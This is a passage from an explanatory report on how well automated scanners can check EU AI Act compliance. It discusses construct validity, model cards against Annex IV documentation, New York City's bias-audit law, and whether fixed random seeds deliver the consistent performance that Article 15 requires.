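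Testing a system can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none, whereas a sound analysis can cover every possible run by using the right approximations (Møller and Schwartzbach, *Static Program Analysis*, 2024). In practice, few tools for large programs are fully sound. The manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* (Communications of the ACM, 2015) observes that practical tools which analyse whole programs precisely and at scale all leave something out, and that their builders treat soundness as an engineering choice.

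Developers can also make the code easier to check. *The Two Boundaries* says that the way to make such questions decidable is to restrict what programs can express. For example, a company could require every hiring decision to go through a single function that writes the record before it returns the answer, and ban the programming tricks that would let other code bypass it. A tool would then only have to check that function and confirm that no other code calls the model. Finding the function's name in the code would still prove little by itself, but together with those two checks it would be good evidence that the code records every decision.

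### Facts that are not in the repository

Even perfect analysis of the code would leave some questions open. Suppose two companies run identical copies of a hiring system. One keeps its logs for a year and has trained staff review them every week, while a server setting at the other deletes the logs each night. Any tool that reads only the repository must give both companies the same result, so it will be wrong about one of them.

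The intended purpose is often missing as well, so some tools ask the user for it. The code also reveals little about how the organisation works. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, argues that documentation can help people notice and discuss risks, but can also become an expensive ritual. The outcome depends on whether teams use the documents to work through problems or write them afterwards to satisfy a requirement. Both habits can produce the same file, so someone reading it may not be able to tell which the team followed.

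The other large omission is live data. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) observes that companies usually assess compliance before deployment, using documents and declared uses, and seldom compare the results with how people actually use the system. If a hiring system trained on applications from graduates starts receiving applications from career changers, its error rate may rise even though the code hasn't changed. A model card can then go out of date, as it did in the earlier chatbot example. Paul and Nandy don't count this as a defect of model cards, since they were designed to communicate, not to decide whether a system may be released.

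### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. They call these things constructs, and say a measure has construct validity if it captures what its makers intend. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this approach to computer systems. It distinguishes validity from reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar results. A code scanner is usually very reliable, because the same version with the same settings gives the same repository the same score every time. That score can still be invalid, just as a scale can consistently read five kilos too high.

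Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. The right-hand column applies each one to a scanner's score for record-keeping.

| Aspect | Question about a record-keeping score |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to engineers who know the systems? |
| Content | Do the checks cover what the records contain and how long they last, and leave out irrelevant features? |
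| Convergent | Does the score agree with a trusted measure of record quality? |
| Discriminant | Does the score mostly reflect something else, such as tidy code? |
| Predictive | Can investigators reconstruct more decisions from systems with higher scores? |
| Hypothesis | Does the score support reasonable expectations, such as better records after a logging overhaul? |
| Consequential | What happens once companies and authorities start to use the score? |

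Most scanners can pass the first test, since a project with a logging library seems more likely to keep records. The convergent test is easy to misuse. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with another unvalidated measure gives a false sense of security. If two scanners both look for "import logging", their agreement provides almost no evidence about the logs.

Their healthcare example shows how a plausible proxy can fail. Some American hospitals chose patients for extra care using software that predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. In one model that researchers examined, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black. The errors fell mainly on one group, and a scanner's errors could also fall mainly on one group, such as small teams that write their own logging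 code.

Construct validity is a matter of degree and needs several kinds of evidence. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it "is not a yes/no box to be checked". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes later work by Wallach and others that divides measurement into four stages: a broad background concept, a precise version of it, an instrument and the resulting measurements. For a compliance scanner, these correspond roughly to the harm, the standard, the check and the score. The first two gaps described above lie between neighbouring stages. The target effect comes later, when people respond to the score, and belongs under consequential validity.

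Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that about half the articles introducing them discussed validity, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

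In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity by running 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and checking whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank the models similarly. For safety concepts such as bias and refusal, the rankings often agreed only weakly. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

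Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ, a widely reported score, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that one is badly made, because a concept like bias may have several distinct parts.

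These studies concern tests that run a model, so they are only indirect evidence about code scanners. They do show that a test can run a system and still measure the wrong thing. Their method is also easy to apply to scanners. If a scanner's record-keeping score correlated more strongly with its documentation score than with the quality of the logs, the record-keeping score would probably be measuring how tidy the developers are.

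### What a validation study would need

To find the likelihood ratio of a real indicator, researchers would have to compare scan results with the working systems. This would test what *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls criterion validity, the correlation between a score and an external criterion for the thing it is supposed to measure. For similar studies in medicine, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that a report on a test's accuracy should include, and most apply equally well to a scanner.

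The researchers would define the population, such as hiring systems in commercial use, and draw a random sample from it. They would fix the scanner's version, settings and pass mark in advance. They would need a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a system has the property. For record-keeping, they could pick 20 past decisions at random from each system and give only the logs to independent assessors, who would try to reconstruct the applicant's data, the model version, the score, the threshold and any human intervention. The researchers would check these reconstructions against other evidence and might call a system's records adequate if at least 19 of the 20 were correct. The assessors must not know the scan results, because the results could influence borderline judgements.

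Every system in the sample needs the full examination, whether or not it passes the scan. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that researchers who verify only positive results overestimate the share of true cases that the test detects and underestimate the share of healthy people that it clears. Similarly, auditors who inspected only systems that pass would not learn which failing systems are adequate.

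Selecting systems already known to be good or bad causes a different problem. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that when researchers select patients this way, they generally can't calculate the chance of disease after a test result, because they don't know the size of the population the cases came from. Muzondo's 13 test files for Regula have the same limitation, since he chose how many would be risky and how many harmless.

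The sample also has to be large enough. If a study of 100 systems produced the numbers in the invented example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the likelihood ratio would run from about 1.3 to 1.9 for a pass and from 0.02 to 0.86 for a fail. The interval for a fail is wide because only one adequate system failed, and it means a fail could be anything from near-proof of bad records to almost no information. With 400 systems in the same proportions, that interval would narrow to between 0.05 and 0.33. Such a study would be expensive, since examining 20 decisions per system means 8,000 reconstructions, and companies would have to open their logs to outsiders.

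Bossuyt and colleagues emphasise that a test's error rates vary with the setting, so results from large banks may not apply to start-ups. They also ask researchers to disclose their funding and the funder's role, which matters here because most of the existing accuracy figures come from the tools' own makers. A study of record quality would not show whether good records reduce harm. To find out, researchers would have to follow the systems over time and check, for example, whether rejected applicants who complain get a correct explanation.

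A scanner's accuracy could also fall once developers know what it looks for. To measure this, researchers could scan every project in a study but show the results to only a random half of the teams. Six months later, they would scan the projects again and have assessors examine both groups' logs. If the teams that saw their results passed more often but their logs were no better, the difference in pass rates would be the effect of developers targeting the scanner's checks.

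## Model cards and technical documentation

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, when developers mostly compared models by their overall score on a test set. A good overall score can hide poor results for a minority, so they asked developers to report results separately for demographic and other relevant groups and combinations of those groups.

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) lists the nine sections of the model card proposal: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results by group, ethical considerations, and caveats. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, adopted the term and displays each model's README file under the label "Model Card", but it does not check what the file contains.

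### What Article 11 and Annex IV require

Article 11 of the AI Act requires technical documentation, but not a model card. The provider must write the documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine items that the documentation must contain, as far as they apply to the system. The right-hand column below compares these items with the usual contents of a model card.

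| Annex IV item | What the provider must supply | What a typical card offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, provider, version, hardware, connected software, user interface, instructions for use | Purpose, developer and version |
| 2. Development | Design choices and their reasons, architecture, origin and labelling of data, oversight assessment, security measures, signed and dated test reports | A summary of the training, sometimes of the data |
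| 3. Functioning and control | Limits, accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, oversight measures | The 2019 format covers limits and group results, but most cards leave them out |
| 4. Metrics | Why the performance metrics suit this system | The metrics, seldom with reasons |
| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of the Article 9 process | Nothing |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | A version number or date |
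| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used in their place | Nothing |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Nothing |
| 9. Monitoring after release | The system for evaluating performance in use, including the monitoring plan | Nothing |

Most of the missing items concern the whole system or the company behind it, while a card describes a model. For the hiring system, a good card might report how accurately the model ranks applicants of different ages. Annex IV also covers the screen where a recruiter sees the ranking, how the recruiter can overrule it, and the plan for detecting when the ranking starts to go wrong. A provider can put the card in the technical file, but it would fill only part of the first four items.

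The simplified form for smaller firms now also covers "small mid-caps", according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. ACT, a trade association, puts the size limit at under 750 employees and €150 million in turnover in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). The form changes how much detail a firm must give, but the firm must still cover all nine items.

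Documentation can be checked at five levels, each harder to automate than the one before: whether the file exists, whether it has the right headings, whether there is text under them, whether that text was accurate when written, and whether it is still accurate.

### Files and headings

Having a model card on Hugging Face is little evidence that a model is well documented. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted 1,247,149 cards in 2025, covering 67 per cent of the models on the site. Half had fewer than about 238 words, and the shortest was 11 characters long. A scanner that checks only whether the file exists would pass them all.

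A search for headings is more selective. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 Hugging Face repositories from October 2022 in *What's documented in AI?*, and found that 32,111 (43 per cent) had a model card. They used software to search each card for keywords that mark the usual sections, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
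|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Fewer than half the repositories had a card, and only about 7 per cent had a card with a limitations section. Few cards had an environmental section, and 85 per cent of those sections came word for word from the templates of two model-building tools. A section taken from a template can still contain a correct figure, but it doesn't show that the developer thought about the environmental impact.

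Later counts don't settle whether cards have improved. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90 per cent, but explanations of how the model reaches its output in only about 20 per cent. The figure for metrics is far above the 15 per cent that Liang and colleagues found for evaluation sections. But the sample was small and the method was different, so the gap could reflect the choice of cards as much as any change in practice.

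The OECD's *Model Card Regulatory Check* page describes a pilot app that loads a model card from Hugging Face, scans it for specific headings and compares them with Article 13, on transparency, in the November 2022 draft. The app checks only for headings, so a card with nothing written under them would pass. In *Compliance Cards*, Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) describe the app as apparently discontinued and argue that a model card alone doesn't provide enough information for many systems.

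### Filled fields

Even trained readers disagree about the quality of the text under a heading. Bhat and colleagues first tried to rate how accurately and clearly documents described their models, but their raters agreed too rarely. They settled on 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a document covers a topic, and applied them to 132 documents: 50 from Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub projects that use model cards, 28 from companies, and 30 from GitHub projects that don't mention model cards.

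Eighteen of the 22 topics appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32 per cent described uses to avoid, and 35 per cent discussed ethics or bias in any way. Fewer than 10 per cent backed that discussion with a measurement. The Hugging Face documents covered about as much as those from projects that don't mention model cards, while those from companies and GitHub projects that chose the format covered more. The samples were not random, but the pattern suggests that a card is better evidence of care when the developer chose to write one than when a website applies the label to every README.

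A card could also get a yes for providing very little information. One card's phrase "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" counted as a description of the intended input, although it left unclear whether the model suits news, reviews or chat messages. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, got the same yes. It gives the exact image size and lists possible errors for objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20 per cent obscured, or in poor light.

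Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found a similar gap on a much larger scale. They used a tool that collects information from a Hugging Face repository into a machine-readable inventory and scores that inventory for completeness. Of 97,940 inventories, 99.99 per cent had a description, but only 211 (0.22 per cent) had one that was more than a placeholder. Every inventory also earned the full 20 points for required fields, such as a format name and serial number, regardless of whether anyone had documented anything about the model.

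The 0.22 per cent probably understates how much developers write. The same tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, whereas more than half of the documents that Bhat and colleagues read contained one, so the tool seems to miss some of what the cards contain. The study is strong evidence that placeholders can raise a completeness score, but weaker evidence of what is in the cards.

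Two proposals try to make completed fields more useful. In one, *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs*, Młodawski and Wolniak keep the technical documentation in Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Seven text files follow the order of Annex IV, and each passage is tagged with the clause it addresses. A language model can write a first draft, marking doubtful statements with the word VERIFY. A human expert resolves those marks and approves the text. Software then blocks the product's release if an item is empty, a mark remains, or someone has declared an item "not applicable" without giving a reason.

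This arrangement prevents forgotten sections and records who approved what. But the software detects only whether the word VERIFY has been removed, so the result is the same whether an expert checked a figure or just deleted the word. Młodawski and Wolniak warn that teams may treat the templates as a formality. They illustrate the framework with an imaginary credit-scoring company that produces a 17-page file. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, however, and they caution that the framework alone may not be enough for high-risk systems. They have not yet reported a trial in a real company.

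Marino and colleagues replace prose with structured data. The provider fills in a card for the whole project, while suppliers fill in separate cards for each dataset and model. A program applies if-then rules to the combined answers and predicts whether the project complies with the Act. Separate cards suit the way firms build AI from other companies' parts, and checking them together can catch problems that aren't visible in any single card, such as a dataset whose documented purpose doesn't match that of the hiring system.

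However, the program relies on the answers people enter. If a supplier wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether it examined its data for bias, the program will apply its rules correctly to a false answer. Marino and colleagues leave verifying the answers and measuring the program's accuracy to future work.

### True when written

Checking whether a model card is accurate requires comparing it with the model. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model Hubs and Beyond* for the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people examined 39 elements of each card and found that 96 per cent of the cards contained nothing on bias, risks and limitations, and 68 per cent contained nothing on the training data. About 60 per cent of the models had no reported score.

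The researchers then ran the models on three public datasets. Of the models with a usable reported score, about 88 per cent did worse than their cards indicated, and the researchers concluded that developers had overstated performance. The results don't establish this, because almost none of the cards identified the test data. The researchers had to substitute datasets from similar fields, and a model often does worse on unfamiliar text even if its developer reported the original result honestly. The study does show that readers couldn't check most of the scores, and that the scores were a poor guide to performance on other data. Reported scores averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the models averaged 0.41 on a new set of Reddit comments.

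The same data allow a rough test of whether complete documentation indicates a good model. The share of fully documented elements correlated at 0.62 with a model's rank by downloads. Its correlation with the model's performance was only 0.15 to 0.23 in six of seven comparisons and close to zero in the seventh. This is a problem for any compliance score that treats a full card as a sign that the system works well. It isn't a defect of the cards, because a truthful card can describe a poor model.

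Software can check some statements in a model card, such as the model's licence or architecture, against the repository. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) used language models to write cards and a panel of other models to compare each section with the files that the card cited. In 22 cards with errors, the panel rejected an average of 1.41 sections per card, about 4 per cent of the card. But a card can match the files and still be wrong, for example if it repeats a README's false claim that the training data is balanced.

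Marino and colleagues point to two ways of checking performance figures when the model is confidential. Hugging Face has offered to run evaluations on its own servers and sign the results digitally. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, could show that a model achieved a stated accuracy without revealing the model, though it may be slow. Neither method can confirm that a provider has foreseen the likely misuses of a hiring system, because that requires judgement.

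### Still true today

Software can flag a possibly outdated card by comparing dates, for example when a developer replaced the model in June but last edited the card in March. Młodawski and Wolniak's release gates could make such a lapse harder, because each product update must refer to an approved version of the documentation. But a developer can still pass a date check by fixing a typo in the card.

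Date checks also miss changes outside the repository, such as the arrival of career changers in the earlier hiring example. The provider would have to measure accuracy again to discover that the card's figure was out of date, as the monitoring plan in item 9 of Annex IV should require.

### Posted audits in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, the visible sign of compliance is a published document. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion has had to have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish information about it and notify candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the auditor must calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the ratio for women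 is 0.5.

Such an audit gives more direct evidence of the property than a model card does, because it measures outcomes. But the law doesn't require an employer to do anything about a low ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two published audits may therefore have examined different things.

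For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the documents of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer with no audit on its website might be violating the law, but it might also use no such tool or have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, which employers largely determine for themselves. The paper's title refers to this ambiguity. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

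The city agency responsible for enforcement also had trouble telling these cases apart. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance across 32 companies, while the agency had found one. The agency struggled most with employers that had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's notice, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The 17 cases are potential violations, but the difference suggests that checking what employers had posted was a poor way to find those that should have posted something and hadn't.

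A missing document is strong evidence only if someone knows it was due. The EU's database of high-risk systems may help, because providers of most Annex III systems must register them, and an authority can then ask for the technical file. It won't help with a provider that wrongly decides its system isn't high-risk and leaves no record of that decision.

### The case for cards

A model card is meant to help people who didn't build a model decide whether to use it, and to make developers consider its risks while they can still change it. Bhat and colleagues tested the second purpose with DocML, an add-on that displays the card's sections beside the code as a data scientist works. In a lab study with 16 participants, those who had the tool considered the model's context and ethical issues more deliberately. The study was small and did not measure whether the resulting models were safer, but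 it suggests that a prompt during development can do more than a form filled in afterwards.

Users may value cards as well. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 48 per cent) in one batch of 16 models, but rose no more than in the comparison group in the other batch of 26. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday depressed the larger batch's result, but the three weeks after both batches' uploads included the holiday, so the difference remains unexplained.

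A Hugging Face employee wrote those cards, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. A detailed card can therefore come from someone who had no part in developing the model, which limits what it reveals about the developers. The short writing time also makes a missing card more informative. If a company sells a hiring system and nobody has spent 40 minutes describing the model, it is reasonable to doubt that anyone has done the much longer work that Annex IV requires.

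Gaps in documentation also tend to occur together. Erfan and colleagues found that 49 per cent of inventories with both a research paper and a named dataset reported technical limitations, compared with 7 per cent of those with neither. An inventory with neither is therefore a reasonable place to look for other omissions.

A provider of a high-risk system would breach Article 11 if it had no technical documentation at all, but a missing model card in a repository would not itself be a breach, since the provider may keep the full file in another system. When a scanner finds no card, the company has good reason to ask where its Annex IV documentation is and who last checked it.

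## Random seeds and consistent performance

The hiring company's training script also fixes the seed of its random-number generator, and a scanner may count this towards Article 15's requirement that a system perform consistently. Training a neural network uses random numbers to set the model's starting weights (the adjustable numbers that it learns) and the order of the training examples. It also uses them to choose how to alter some examples for variety and which parts of the network to switch off briefly so that the model doesn't simply memorise the data. Fixing the seed makes these random numbers the same in every run.

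A trained ranking model can usually score an applicant without random numbers, but a language model usually uses them to generate text. It calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), then draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, so the seed doesn't affect the choice.

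### How a scanner looks for a seed

In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, the command to set a seed is "torch.manual_seed(42)", where any whole number can replace 42. Shotwell (2026), in *Three Questions Every EU AI Act Auditor Will Ask*, describes how version 1.12.0 of AIR Blackbox searches for such commands. The search covers Python's generator, NumPy, TensorFlow, JAX, and PyTorch on ordinary processors and GPUs, the graphics chips on which most training runs. A machine-learning project that sets none of these seeds fails, and one that sets only some gets a warning. Shotwell's reason is that a single missing seed breaks reproducibility, but that is true only of the generators a program uses, so a project written entirely in PyTorch doesn't need a TensorFlow seed.

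A search for the command also can't establish that it does its job, as in this invented script:

```python
import torch
from ranking import Ranker, train

ranker = Ranker()
torch.manual_seed(42)
train(ranker)
```

The fourth line creates the model and draws its starting weights before the script sets the seed. Each run therefore starts from different weights and can end with a different model, even though the file contains the command that the scanner checks for.

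### What Article 15 asks for

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle", but Article 15 doesn't mention seeds.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act does not define "consistent". They suggest it could mean low variance over time in a measure such as accuracy. They also call variation from random starting weights unavoidable and say the acceptable amount depends on the context. On their reading, the hiring company would have to keep measuring its system's accuracy after release, and setting a seed in the training script would not replace those measurements.

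In Article 15(4), robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. According to Nolte and colleagues, researchers often measure it by how little a model's accuracy drops when it is tested on altered data instead of ordinary test data.

Shotwell says a system violates Article 15 if the same model, seed and input give different outputs on two types of Nvidia GPU, but nothing in the article's wording supports this. An applicant might score 0.8312 on one GPU and 0.8313 on the other, and the system would be just as accurate on both.

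He adds that reproducibility is mandatory under SR 11-7, the American guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. Two days after his post, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance describes testing models, comparing their outputs with real outcomes and monitoring them in use, but doesn't require banks to be able to repeat a training run. It isn't enforceable in itself, and it doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

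People use "reproducible" and "consistent" for at least four different properties, and a seed helps with only one of them.

| Property | What it means for the hiring system | What a fixed seed contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The company trains again with the same code, data and machine, and gets the same model | Usually necessary, but not enough |
| Reproducibility | Another team follows the description with its own code or machines and reaches a similar accuracy | Almost nothing, since a sound result shouldn't depend on one seed |
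| Stability across seeds | Models trained with different seeds work about equally well | Nothing |
| Robustness | The ranking stays accurate when CVs have typos or an unusual layout | Nothing |

### What a seed leaves uncontrolled in training

Even repeatability isn't guaranteed by a fixed seed, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and then does the same with the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds up to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. A GPU works on parts of a large sum in parallel, and in some operations it adds the parts in whatever order they arrive, so the total can differ between runs.

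*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes two more causes. Libraries often have several kernels (small GPU programs) for the same operation. A library may time them at the start of a run and use the fastest, which can vary between runs. When several processes load the training data at once, they may also deliver it in a different order from the one the seed set. A new library version or another type of GPU can also introduce different kernels.

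To measure the effect, Pham and colleagues trained six image-recognition networks 2,304 times, in sets of 16 runs with the same code, data, software and hardware. In some sets they also fixed every seed. For four of the networks, the table shows the largest accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst runs of a set.

| Network | Seeds not fixed | Seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
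| ResNet38 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WideResNet | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Fixing the seeds made a large difference to LeNet5, a small network. Without fixed seeds, four of its 16 runs started from unlucky weights and learned almost nothing. For the three larger networks, fixing the seeds made no statistically significant difference to the spread. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports a similar result from training another network 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy among the runs that shared a seed was still about three quarters of that among the others.

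Removing a major source of randomness changes little because training amplifies small differences. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen, who changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent and got models that performed substantially differently. If a change that small is enough, any one remaining source of randomness can produce much of the usual spread.

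Accuracy on a single class can also vary more than overall accuracy. In one set of WideResNet runs with fixed seeds, accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1 to 90.5 per cent. The test included only 21 camels, of which the worst model recognised eight and the best 19. This was the most extreme result across many classes and sets of runs, and a larger sample of camels would probably show a smaller gap. Still, both models were tested on the same 21 pictures, and their overall accuracy differed by less than three points. A hiring model could likewise change little overall while becoming much worse for one group of applicants.

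These experiments used software from 2020 or earlier. PyTorch and TensorFlow now have settings that force operations to run the same way each time, and AIR Blackbox is right to check for them. Coakley and Gundersen used such settings, fixed the software versions, trained on a single type of GPU, and confirmed in short trial runs that the same seed gave identical results on different machines in their cluster. So developers can make training repeatable if they control the whole setup.

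AIR Blackbox's third check in this area works against consistent performance. It flags code that requires a GPU and passes code that switches to a CPU when there is no GPU. Switching stops the program from crashing, but it also lets it run on more kinds of hardware, which makes different outputs more likely.

### Different answers at temperature zero

A language model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same prompt even when random sampling is turned off. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

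Thinking Machines found that the operations a language model uses to produce text normally give the same result each time if the server receives exactly the same set of requests, even though GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, which many engineers would have blamed for varying answers. But the set of requests changes, and a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Its kernels split up their sums differently depending on the batch's size, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is, which no seed in the user's code can control.

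The company rewrote the kernels so that they always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new kernels are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new kernels.

Some providers accept a seed with each request but may not guarantee identical output. *The Deterministic Seed Your Provider Treated as a Hint, Not a Contract* (Pan, 2026) describes a team whose automated test sent the same prompt and seed each time and expected the same text. The test began to fail about once in 50 runs. The provider had promised only "best-effort determinism" in its documentation. A scanner that searched the team's code for a seed would have found one, even though the output could vary. This is a single anecdote from a personal blog, and it doesn't name the provider.

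The hiring company needs to know how often such differences change a decision. If its system uses a language model to score CVs and invites everyone above 0.7, an applicant might score 0.71 on a quiet morning and 0.69 on a busy one. The Feynman test doesn't show how often this would happen, because it compared wording, and both birthplaces are correct. Identical outputs wouldn't make the system accurate either, since it could reject the same qualified applicant every time.

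### What one seed hides

Suppose the hiring company trains its model three times with seed 42 and gets 84 per cent accuracy each time (the figures are invented). The spread is zero, so the model looks perfectly consistent. The company then tries four other seeds with the same code and data.

| Seed | Accuracy, all applicants | Accuracy, applicants over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84% | 81% |
| 1 | 83% | 70% |
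| 2 | 85% | 79% |
| 3 | 76% | 62% |
| 4 | 82% | 78% |
| Mean | 82% | 74% |

Across seeds, overall accuracy ranges from 76 to 85 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. By chance, seed 42 gave somewhat higher accuracy than is typical overall, and much higher accuracy for older applicants. Seed 1 is almost as accurate overall but 11 points less accurate for applicants over 50. Repeating seed 42 a hundred times would not have shown these differences between seeds.

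The company sells only one trained model, so if the model from seed 42 really is 84 per cent accurate, the poor result from seed 3 does applicants no harm. The other seeds' results become relevant when the company retrains on a new year's applications. Tiny changes can alter the outcome of training, so keeping seed 42 is unlikely to preserve its advantage, and the next model could perform like any row of the table.

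How much real models vary depends on the task. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 training runs. The 100 versions of ResNet20, an image classifier, ended within 1.2 percentage points of one another. Autoformer, a forecasting model, varied far more. On one dataset, its average error was 0.46 at the best point in training, with a gap of 0.09 between the best and worst runs. Image classifiers with good average performance did not reliably have a small spread. None of the experiments used hiring data, so their results can't be used to calculate how much the company's model varies.

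A single run can also mislead a company choosing between two models. In the sets with fixed seeds, Pham and colleagues found that ResNet56 averaged 91.2 per cent and ResNet38 averaged 90.3. But ResNet56's worst run scored 90.4 and ResNet38's best scored 91.4, so someone who trained each model once might have chosen the weaker one.

But some of the variation is less serious than it looks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that seeds that did well on one test set did no better than average on a second. So part of the spread comes from which examples happen to be in the test, and a company that tries many seeds and publishes the best score will probably overstate its model's accuracy.

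### Rerunning and reporting the spread

For a system already in use, the company could send the same 1,000 past applications through it twice, once at a quiet hour and once at a busy one, and count the decisions that change. Software can automate part of this comparison. One package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, reads the code to decide which functions are safe to run, then tests them by running them repeatedly and reports an input that gave different results on two runs.

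The company could train the model with ten seeds and report the average, spread and worst result, overall and for each group of applicants. It would then use data that played no part in choosing the seed to test the model it intends to sell, since Article 15 requires it to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

Testing ten seeds can still miss rare failures. Coakley and Gundersen found an average of 2.8 unusually poor runs per 100 in forecasting and one per 100 in image classification. If 3 per cent of seeds give a poor model, ten runs have a 74 per cent chance of missing all of them, and even 50 runs have a 22 per cent chance. The company should therefore test every retrained model before release, even if earlier models were stable.

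Whether a developer can repeat training with different seeds depends on the model. Training a small ranking model ten times may take an afternoon, but almost no one can train a large language model ten times. A firm that rents access to someone else's model can't retrain it at all, though it can repeat its requests and vary the seeds in any fine-tuning it does itself.

Checklists can at least list the right evidence. *Article 15*, a list of ways to demonstrate compliance from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes recorded tests of the system under difficult or imperfect conditions. Such tests are much closer to the legal requirement than a seed is, but the item is a yes-or-no question, so a poor test report could also satisfy it.

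Setting a seed is still useful because it makes errors in the training code easier to track down, and a project without one probably can't recreate its model exactly. But if an authority wants to know why the system rejected someone last March, a saved copy of the model that was running then will be more useful than the seed used to train it.

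## Logging libraries and record-keeping

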